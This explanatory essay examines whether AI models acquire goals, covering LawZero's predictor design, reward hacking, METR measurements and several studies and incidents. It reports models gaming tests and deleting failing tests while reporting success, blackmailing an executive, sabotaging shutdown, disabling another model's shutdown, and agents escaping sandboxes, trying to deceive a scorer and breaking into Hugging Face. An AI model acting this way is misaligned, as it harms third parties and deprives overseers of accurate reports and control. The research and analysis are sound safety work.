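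One source is imitation, since a model that learns to continue people's writing may pick up their habits of flattering, lying and clinging to life. LawZero's system would convert the sentence "The bridge is safe" into a record that Anna wrote it, with the date and place. The system would then have to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe, since Anna may be an engineer or may be trying to sell the bridge. In the same way, it would treat "I don't want to die" as evidence about whoever wrote it, and would have no reason to adopt the statement as its own.

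The other source is reward. A chatbot that earns rewards when people like its answers may learn to tell them what they want to hear. LawZero's predictor would train on a fixed set of data, and it would not be rewarded or penalized for the effects of its answers. This property, called consequence invariance, means that engineers could not even choose between two versions by checking which made better forecasts after release.

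This strictness matters because some forecasts make themselves true. If a trusted AI gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors may take their money out and make that figure correct. A forecast of 5% would also be correct, because depositors would stay calm. An AI rewarded for accuracy after release might learn to give whichever forecast made the world easier to predict. In LawZero's design, separate code that people can inspect, rather than the predictor, picks between the two forecasts by a written rule, such as taking the safer one.

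The formal definition uses symmetry. If the starting assumptions treat some futures as equally likely, swapping those futures throughout a question must not change the probability that a consequence-invariant predictor gives. For example, suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and each published forecast influences the next step. Swapping left and right shows that the forecasts' push at −3 must be the opposite of their push at +3. A predictor that secretly steered the marker to +5 would fail this test, because it would push right in both places. But a predictor that steered it to 0 would pass, because it would push left at +3 and right at −3. The 2026 paper points out this limit. It also applies the requirement to the training process rather than the finished predictor, because any real predictor will make some lopsided errors.

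### What LawZero has shown so far

In January 2026, Bengio said he was now very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). The case LawZero published that July is a mathematical argument about what training is likely to produce. It calls a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of some specified disaster beyond a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. The central theorem is

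probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted by how far their answers are from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of distance, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only to show scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

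Assuming that the errors are independent is generous, though. A single mistaken belief, for example that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share could be as high as one in 100. Training should correct the belief if the data contradict it. Otherwise, the predictor is making an honest mistake, which the theorem doesn't cover.

They expect C to be small as well, because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar error levels. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

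Other parts of the case are unfinished too. The 2026 paper lists what a system for converting text into records must do, but doesn't supply one. The network might hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. Small risks might also add up. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of disaster by more than 1.05, and each answer multiplies them by 1.01. Every answer would pass, but if the effects compound, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000. The designers would also need to limit the total increase.

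People must also tell the guardrail what counts as harm, which is the problem Byrnes found in LeCun's design. LawZero's researchers say a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their system can at least consider several readings of a rule. In the flooded hotel, the guardrail counted only harm to people in the ballroom. If a Scientist AI gave a 30% probability to the reading that includes the guests upstairs, it would put the risk of forbidden harm from the gas heaters at 30% × 20%, or 6%. That is above the 1% limit, so the guardrail would block the plan.

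LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio has since said, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that recent incidents made him expect trouble sooner, so LawZero turned to goals it could reach earlier. It now wants to show that AI can be trained in a way that doesn't almost always lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by cheating.

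### LeCun's objection

Bengio presented his idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and LeCun responded in a post that the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces. By LeCun's account, Bengio had said that AI should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals would give it drives and desires. LeCun replied, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended the opposite approach, building systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

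Bengio had made a narrower claim in January. Infobae quotes him as saying AI could be built without hidden goals or agendas of its own, which does not rule out goals that people assign openly.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "objective". Engineers train weather-forecasting software by reducing the gap between its forecasts and the actual weather. The software would be useless without that objective, but it doesn't steer the weather. A farmer uses the forecast to decide when to harvest, and the goal of a dry harvest is the farmer's. Bengio's predictor has a training objective too. LeCun is right that a useful system needs an objective somewhere, but that doesn't mean the finished system must steer towards an outcome in the world.

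His objection is stronger for work that consists of acting, such as clearing a dinner table, which a forecast alone can't do. Bengio and his co-authors had already explained in 2025 how a user could get a predictor to do this kind of work. The user writes a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out each answer and feeds back the result. They listed this as a risk, but the 2026 paper includes a controlled version in its plan, with any goals in separate code and the predictor checking each action.

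That arrangement is much like LeCun's, since both include a world model, a planner and guardrails. The difference is that the part of Bengio's system that judges danger gains nothing when the task succeeds. It may still make mistakes that a planner could exploit, as in the flooded hotel.

Bengio and LeCun also agree about language models more than LeCun's post suggests, since both think imitation makes these models unsafe. Bengio's group accepts that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, but says that companies usually give it some through further training. Neither man accepts Andreessen's view that code can't have goals. If Andreessen were right, any AI would already be as disinterested as the one LawZero is trying to build.

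### Why agents may win anyway

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents even if they were safer. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person. If a shop manager takes a minute to approve each price change a tool suggests, she can approve 480 in an eight-hour day. An agent that changes one price every second makes 86,400 changes a day, and the shop doesn't have to pay anyone to approve them.

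Branwen's more original point is that agents also learn better. An agent can decide which data to collect, how long to think about each problem and which other software to use. Suppose a pipeline with 1,024 sections has one leak, and a reading at any joint shows which side the leak is on. A system that chooses where to measure can halve the search each time and find the leak in ten readings, while one that receives the readings in random order needs about 680 on average.

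But a tool can get much of this second advantage, because it can also answer questions about what to measure next. Karnofsky's tool could recommend which data to collect, and Bengio's group plans to use the Scientist AI's probabilities to design experiments, which people could then run. The advantage in speed and cost is harder to match. A company has a reason to remove the manager when a mistake costs less than the manager's time. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Bengio agrees that immediate profits and lower costs push the leading laboratories towards agents.

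Bengio still thinks we can have AI's benefits without building agents. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he said that a cure for cancer would not be worth it if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions of people with bioweapons. But a safer design doesn't stop a competitor from building an agent. In 2012, Karnofsky suggested security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and Bengio's group calls for legislation and international treaties. Accelerationists use the idea of a goalless tool to argue against this kind of restraint, but the people who designed the tool expect it to be necessary.

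If companies build agents anyway, LawZero hopes they will use its predictor to check what the agents do. Bengio told The Guardian that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. TRT World reported that he wanted donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training a predictor on the scale of the leading models. LawZero would then have to keep up with the most capable agents and persuade others to fund the work.

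### Tools that stayed tools

Competition has not turned every successful AI into an agent. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its predictions cover more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It does this one task far better than any person could, without pursuing any goal of its own. A biologist enters a sequence, gets a predicted shape and decides what to do with it.

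AlphaFold also learned without choosing its own data. Its engineers trained it mainly on shapes that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. They then had it predict the shapes of some 350,000 other proteins and trained it further on the predictions with the highest confidence scores. This simple rule for selecting examples was good enough, though an agent might have chosen better ones.

It could stay a tool because its users always ask the same kind of question, laboratories can check the answers, and the experiments that follow take far longer than the few minutes a biologist spends reading the result. Many scientific problems are like this, so Bengio has a good case that people can get much of what they want from AI without agents. Running a company or defending a computer network is different because it takes a long series of actions, and a delay can do harm.

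AlphaFold's narrowness also limits what an agent built around it could do. A program that repeatedly queries AlphaFold and acts on the answers learns only about the shapes of proteins. With a superhuman predictor that can answer any question, the same program could find out how to get money, whom to persuade and how to avoid being switched off.

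## Does training AI models as agents give them goals?

Companies have already built agents out of general predictors. Every language-model chatbot began as a program for continuing text, and engineers have since trained such programs to repair software, book flights and run experiments without a person approving each step. LeCun's description of language models as mere emulators of human writers is a good description of a model that has completed only the first stage of training. Later stages make the model better at achieving outcomes, and researchers disagree about whether it ends up with goals.

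### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Engineers usually train an agent in three stages:

1. In pretraining, they give the model an enormous amount of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. After every guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numbers so that the right token becomes more likely. The model learns to continue a love letter or a tax form. It also learns how people plan, argue and lie, because that helps it predict what they write.
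2. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests with good answers. They also ask people to compare pairs of its answers, and train it to produce the kind that people prefer. Before this stage, a model might continue a question with five more questions. Afterwards it gives an answer.
3. In agentic training, they give it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and tasks that take many steps. The model attempts each task many times, a program marks the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to high marks more likely.

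The third stage, reinforcement learning, works best where a program can grade the results. According to an MIT Technology Review article relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this is why it has improved coding and mathematics so much. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was good.

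The finished model still only produces text. An ordinary program carries out the model's commands in the kind of loop that Bengio and his co-authors warned about, until the model outputs a message that the task is done or uses up its budget. Agentic training also changes the predictor itself so that it performs well in the loop.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". They mean that the model produces one word after another without steering towards any outcome, and that engineers have to train it to act as an optimiser. If an airline redesigns its website, for example, a program with a fixed script for booking flights gets stuck, while an agent looks for the new button. *45 Thoughts About Agents* roughly equates the first models trained as agents with the first reasoning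 models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024.

An agent that looks for the new button has a goal in the functional sense, so Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals doesn't fit the agents that companies now sell. But the customer assigned that goal by asking for a flight. LeCun's claim would be undermined only if training also gave models goals that nobody asked for.

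### What a reward changes

Suppose an online shop charges £5 for delivery on orders under £50 and nothing on larger ones. A bug makes the shop's program charge everyone £5. Engineers make fixing the bug a training task for an AI model and write three tests, for orders of £20, £60 and £80. The model earns a reward of 1 if the program passes all three, and 0 otherwise.

The model can find and correct the faulty line, or it can add an instruction to charge nothing if the order is exactly £60 or exactly £80. Either change earns the full reward, but the second is a simple case of reward hacking, because a customer who spends £70 still pays for delivery.

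Training can't tell the two apart, and it may even favour the cheat. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the push that training gives to each approach is

push = p × (r − r̄)

where p is how often the model takes that approach, r is the reward it earns, and r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. Suppose the bug is hard, so the model repairs the program in 1% of attempts, cheats in 4% and fails in 95%. The average reward is 0.05. The repair gets a push of 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and the cheat gets 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. Both become more common, but training strengthens the cheat four times as much, simply because the model tried it four times as often. If the bug were easy and the model repaired it in 40% of attempts, the repair would get ten times the cheat's push. So engineers should expect more cheating on tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

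Nothing in this calculation gives the model a goal. The training procedure uses the reward, a number, to adjust the model, which need never represent that number. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that many researchers had misunderstood this. He wrote that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that reward strengthens whatever led to it. For example, when someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the pleasure strengthens thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens the pursuit of pleasure for its own sake only if the person was already thinking about how pleasant the pizza would be.

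Turner applied this to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button to teach it to put rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button.

Turner answered two arguments for thinking that training makes models seek reward. The first relies on textbook theorems, which prove that some learning methods end up with the plan that earns the most reward. Those theorems assume that the learner tries everything, and Turner pointed out that a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The second argument is that engineers keep the models that earn high rewards, so they must end up with models that seek reward. Turner replied that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but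 people didn't end up with that as their main aim.

His argument counts against one popular disaster scenario, in which every sufficiently clever agent takes control of its own reward. But it also means that engineers can't learn a model's goal by looking at what they rewarded. The shop's engineers rewarded passing tests because they hoped for working software. A model trained this way might have learned to repair programs, to get tests to pass by any means, or to satisfy whoever is checking. It might also have learned a set of habits that don't amount to a goal. Any of these could have earned the same rewards. LeCun wants AI to have only the goals people give it, but in this kind of training people provide a reward and find out later what the model learned from it.

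Turner's essay covers one family of reinforcement learning methods, and he wrote that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when engineers start from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, including stories about machines that pursue them. It could therefore reason about its reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training could strengthen that reasoning.

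The choice of reward can also introduce a mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it. The shop wants correct delivery charges, and tests are a means to that, so a reward for passing the tests treats the means as the end.

*45 Thoughts About Agents* describes something similar in its author's ordinary use of agents. He would tell an agent to change some code and make sure that all the tests passed. After ten minutes the agent would report success, but in its output he would find a remark that seven tests didn't suit the new code, so it would just remove them. He complains that current agents focus on the main thrust of a task at the expense of everything else.

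His story doesn't show which goal, if any, the agent had learned. An experimenter could find out by hiding the tests. A model that had learned to repair programs would keep repairing them, while one that had learned to make tests pass might look for the hidden tests. If it kept looking after the experimenter had blocked several routes, it would have a modest goal that nobody assigned.

### What longer tasks show

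METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how far agents have come. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. It pays specialists to do most of the tasks, runs the model on the same ones, and fits a curve that can be written as

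P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the person's time, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, one of 320 minutes. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, whereas the 2025 paper had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

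On November 20, 2026, METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which covers much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

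A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a professional does in two days, because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions clear enough for a newcomer and results that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

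The estimates are also imprecise. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

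Still, rising horizons are good evidence of goals in the functional sense. An agent that never recovered from a mistake would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of finishing a 1,000-step job. More plausibly, agents notice when something has gone wrong and try another way. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so nobody could write out the steps in advance.

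However, METR assigned all of these goals. An agent that can work for a week on an assigned task would get the same score whether or not it had goals of its own. When Sacks made his remarks in August 2025, the newest model, GPT-5, had a horizon of about three hours. The growth since then weakens his claim about how closely people must supervise a model, but it isn't evidence of whether models set their own objectives.

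### Do models prefer some outcomes to others?

If a model had goals of its own, it would probably prefer some outcomes even when nobody had given it a task. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

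They then checked whether the answers were consistent. A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a piano should also prefer the parrot to the piano. A model choosing at random would give inconsistent answers for a quarter of such trios, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models did so for less than 1%.

Next, they gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, and chose these numbers so that the probability of a model preferring x to y came as close as possible to

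P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the parrot averages 2 and the bicycle 1, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 92% of the time. The scores also predicted choices that the researchers had held back, and they did so more accurately for larger models.

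Larger models also gave gambles scores close to the average score of the possible results, much as decision theory recommends. Mazeika and colleagues then wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good end. Larger models tended to score the starting points as means to that end, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had scored highest more than 60% of the time.

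Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. More reassuringly, most of the larger models gave low scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

These results count against the idea that a model's stated preferences are random scraps of its training text. The results are weaker evidence of goals, because the models only had to answer questions. A novelist can consistently say what a miser would choose without being a miser. Human writing also contains a fairly stable ranking of good and bad events, which a model could learn the way it learns geography. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared pretraining data explains why the preferences of larger models resemble each other. They also say their results don't show that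 current models actively resist changes to their values.

Researchers could run a better test by giving an agent a dull job, such as sorting a charity's post, in which it could quietly favour one cause over another by doing extra work. If the agent repeatedly did the extra work for causes it had ranked highly, its preferences would be steering its behaviour.

### Blackmail in a made-up office

In a 2025 experiment on what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

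In many versions, the model also had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, so it might have resorted to blackmail to serve that goal. But *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement without a goal conflict, and that the blackmail continued when Anthropic put explicit safety warnings in the prompt. When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, the blackmail almost disappeared.

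In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute say they think research like this repeats a mistake made in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had raised chimpanzees almost as their own children reported that the animals signed remarkable sentences. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly demanded an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

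Summerfield and colleagues argue that experimenters may be prompting AI models in much the same way. According to the published materials for the blackmail study, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that a model can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often one would do so in a real office.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that much of the field's evidence is anecdotal. According to a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the TaskRabbit website to solve a visual puzzle for it, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues add that experimenters tend to count any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of scheming. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the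 board in 74% of games, which they accept as hacking. But the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

These are good reasons not to treat 96% as a forecast, though Anthropic partly met the demand for controls by including a comparison scenario with neither conflict nor threat. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring because, unlike an actor, a model with a real email account may actually send the threat if it slips into the role of a blackmailer. The executive would then face the same threat whether or not the model meant it.

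Summerfield and colleagues also accept that agents already form goals nobody gave them. A coding agent may decide by itself to download software that its task requires, which is a useful instrumental goal. They don't rule out scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

### Why models sometimes resist shutdown

The research group Palisade also reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a task. Palisade gave the models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch off the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when Palisade had told it in advance to comply.

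Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a similar experiment that varied the instructions. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a quick attempt to save its answers.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
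| A shutdown may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. When Gemini had failed to comply, its written reasoning often mentioned finishing the maths or saving its progress, and sometimes the possibility that the shutdown was a trick. The researchers concluded that it was unclear to the model which instruction took priority, and that the experiment provided little evidence of a survival drive. They saw a risk of accidents from unclear instructions rather than a model pursuing its own goals.

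The fourth row of the table is the most persuasive, because a model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted there if anywhere. But no failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. The DeepMind researchers accept that more runs might reveal some resistance. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and in DeepMind's tests they worked less well than DeepMind's own. A safeguard that depends so heavily on wording is hard to rely on when people write instructions in a hurry.

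One commenter on the post disputed the "ambiguity" explanation, arguing that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, which is instrumental convergence, and that it obeyed the clearer instruction only because it put following explicit instructions ahead of finishing. People can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A second commenter distinguished a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which a shutdown would interrupt this particular task, from a general one, in which training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself, and said the narrow version explained all the results. The first commenter replied that the theory had only ever required the narrow version.

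Russell's coffee robot supports that answer, since it had only the narrow reason to protect itself. The DeepMind experiment is consistent with both Russell's argument and LeCun and Zador's. LeCun can also claim that his remedy worked here, because the researchers saw bad behaviour, added a rule about priorities, and the behaviour stopped. The model could not prevent them from adding the rule.

The results of an experiment on newer models are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (April 2026) described a test by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz of whether a model would protect another model from being switched off. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly dealings with the other model. A team at Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed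 to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, and that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. But Dawn Song, whose team ran the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment, told Fortune that its prompts contained no such language.

If nobody told the model to save the other model, then saving it looks like the model's own goal, in the functional sense. But Summerfield's group would want to know what else the story suggested. In novels and films, people often rescue their friends, and a model that reads about a friendly colleague in danger may continue the story the same way. The researchers could test this by replacing the friendly model with something dull, such as a colleague's spreadsheet that someone is about to delete. If models protected the spreadsheet nearly as often, they would seem to be cautious about deleting things. If they protected only other models,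 the case for a specific goal would be much stronger, and stronger still if they did so during ordinary work, with no story about friendship.

### Failures that lead nowhere

Anyone who has used an agent for long has seen it do something senseless that served no purpose at all. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how many of a model's errors are like this. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

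error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes are random.

For example, suppose a model adds up a bill many times, and its answer is £6 too high in half the attempts and £2 too low in the other half. On average it is £2 too high, so bias² is 4. Each answer is £4 away from that average, so the variance is 16. The total error is 20, and the incoherence is 16/20, or 80%. A model that was always £4 too high would have an incoherence of 0, and someone might suspect that it was overcharging on purpose.

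Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, even though they were about equally successful, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the result. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter result was noisier.

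Hägele and colleagues expect that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, a superintelligence that works steadily towards a hidden goal is less likely than many researchers fear. Their prediction would also weaken the arguments about instrumental convergence, which assume an agent that plans consistently enough to do things like keep control of its off switch.

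But the researchers measured incoherence as a share of errors, and the number of errors matters too. A model can become more incoherent while failing far less often, and METR's horizons have grown many times over since these models came out. If a company runs a million tasks, 2% of them fail, and only one failure in twenty is consistent, it still has 1,000 consistent failures. The researchers also found that they could reduce incoherence by combining several attempts or letting the models reason for longer, and companies have good reason to do both.

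Random failures are also easier to deal with, because a second attempt will often succeed. A model that has learned to write code for the three tests will probably do the same next time, and the shop will go on charging for delivery on a £70 order. Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention from researchers.

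## Did the AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026 act on goals of their own?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and nobody had written a story to tempt them into it, as Anthropic had in its blackmail experiment. The incident is therefore better evidence than that experiment of what agents do when a task goes badly.

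### From an impossible task to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet.

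The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and reconstructed these events:

1. On July 8, an agent decided that its task was impossible and left a request for help on a service that all the agents used for downloading software. Others found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages.
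2. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the programs. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way, so they began looking for ways to deceive it.
3. On July 10, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face that someone had left exposed on the internet, and shared them.
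4. On July 11, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, where they reached private data and code.
5. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

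### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly because they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the break-in as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents could produce the flags before they broke in, and many were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution to steal.

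An agent could pass only by getting the scorer to accept its work, and for that it had to know what the scorer checked. Records of other test runs might show this, and Hugging Face might have them. Each step makes sense only as a means to the one before, so these were instrumental goals, like reaching the airport in LeCun's example of a trip to Paris.

The agents' reasoning also rested on a mistake. Hundreds of them attacked a real company to learn how to fool a scorer that read their records, but OpenAI hadn't set one up, so they could have handed in the flags and got full marks.

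This account warrants caution. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They say it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they can't rule out that it lied to them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that led to its actions. But the conclusion about the scorer is also based on what the agents did, since they spent days running experiments to find out how the scorer worked.

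### Did the agents do what they had been asked to do?

Yann LeCun said on October 1 that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable" (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

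The record allows a fairly direct check of the first part.

| What agents did | What OpenAI had told them or intended | What followed when something blocked them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the program in their task | This was the task | When the weakness turned out to be unusable, many looked for ways to cheat |
| Worked out the flag by another method | The instructions said that any other method would fail | They looked for ways to hide how they had got it |
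| Exchanged messages with other agents | OpenAI meant to keep them isolated | After OpenAI wiped an earlier message board, agents built new ones |
| Got onto the internet | The sandbox was supposed to prevent it | After network controls refused one agent, it found another way out |
| Broke into Hugging Face | It was outside the task, and agents recognised this | When Hugging Face cancelled their logins, some reported the loss and waited |

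Only the first row describes something OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI doesn't accept LeCun's description either. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

An apprentice locksmith might have to open a certain lock with a certain pick for an exam, not knowing that somebody has filled the lock with glue. He decides he could still pass if he knew how the examiners give marks, so he breaks into another firm's office to look for old mark sheets. He does all of this to pass the exam, and the exam centre should have checked the lock, but nobody would say he had done exactly what he was asked.

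LeCun is right that the trouble began with the assigned task. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved (93/198 divided by 7/700). If the agents had simply been eager to break into things, agents with easier tasks should have appeared on the board far more often.

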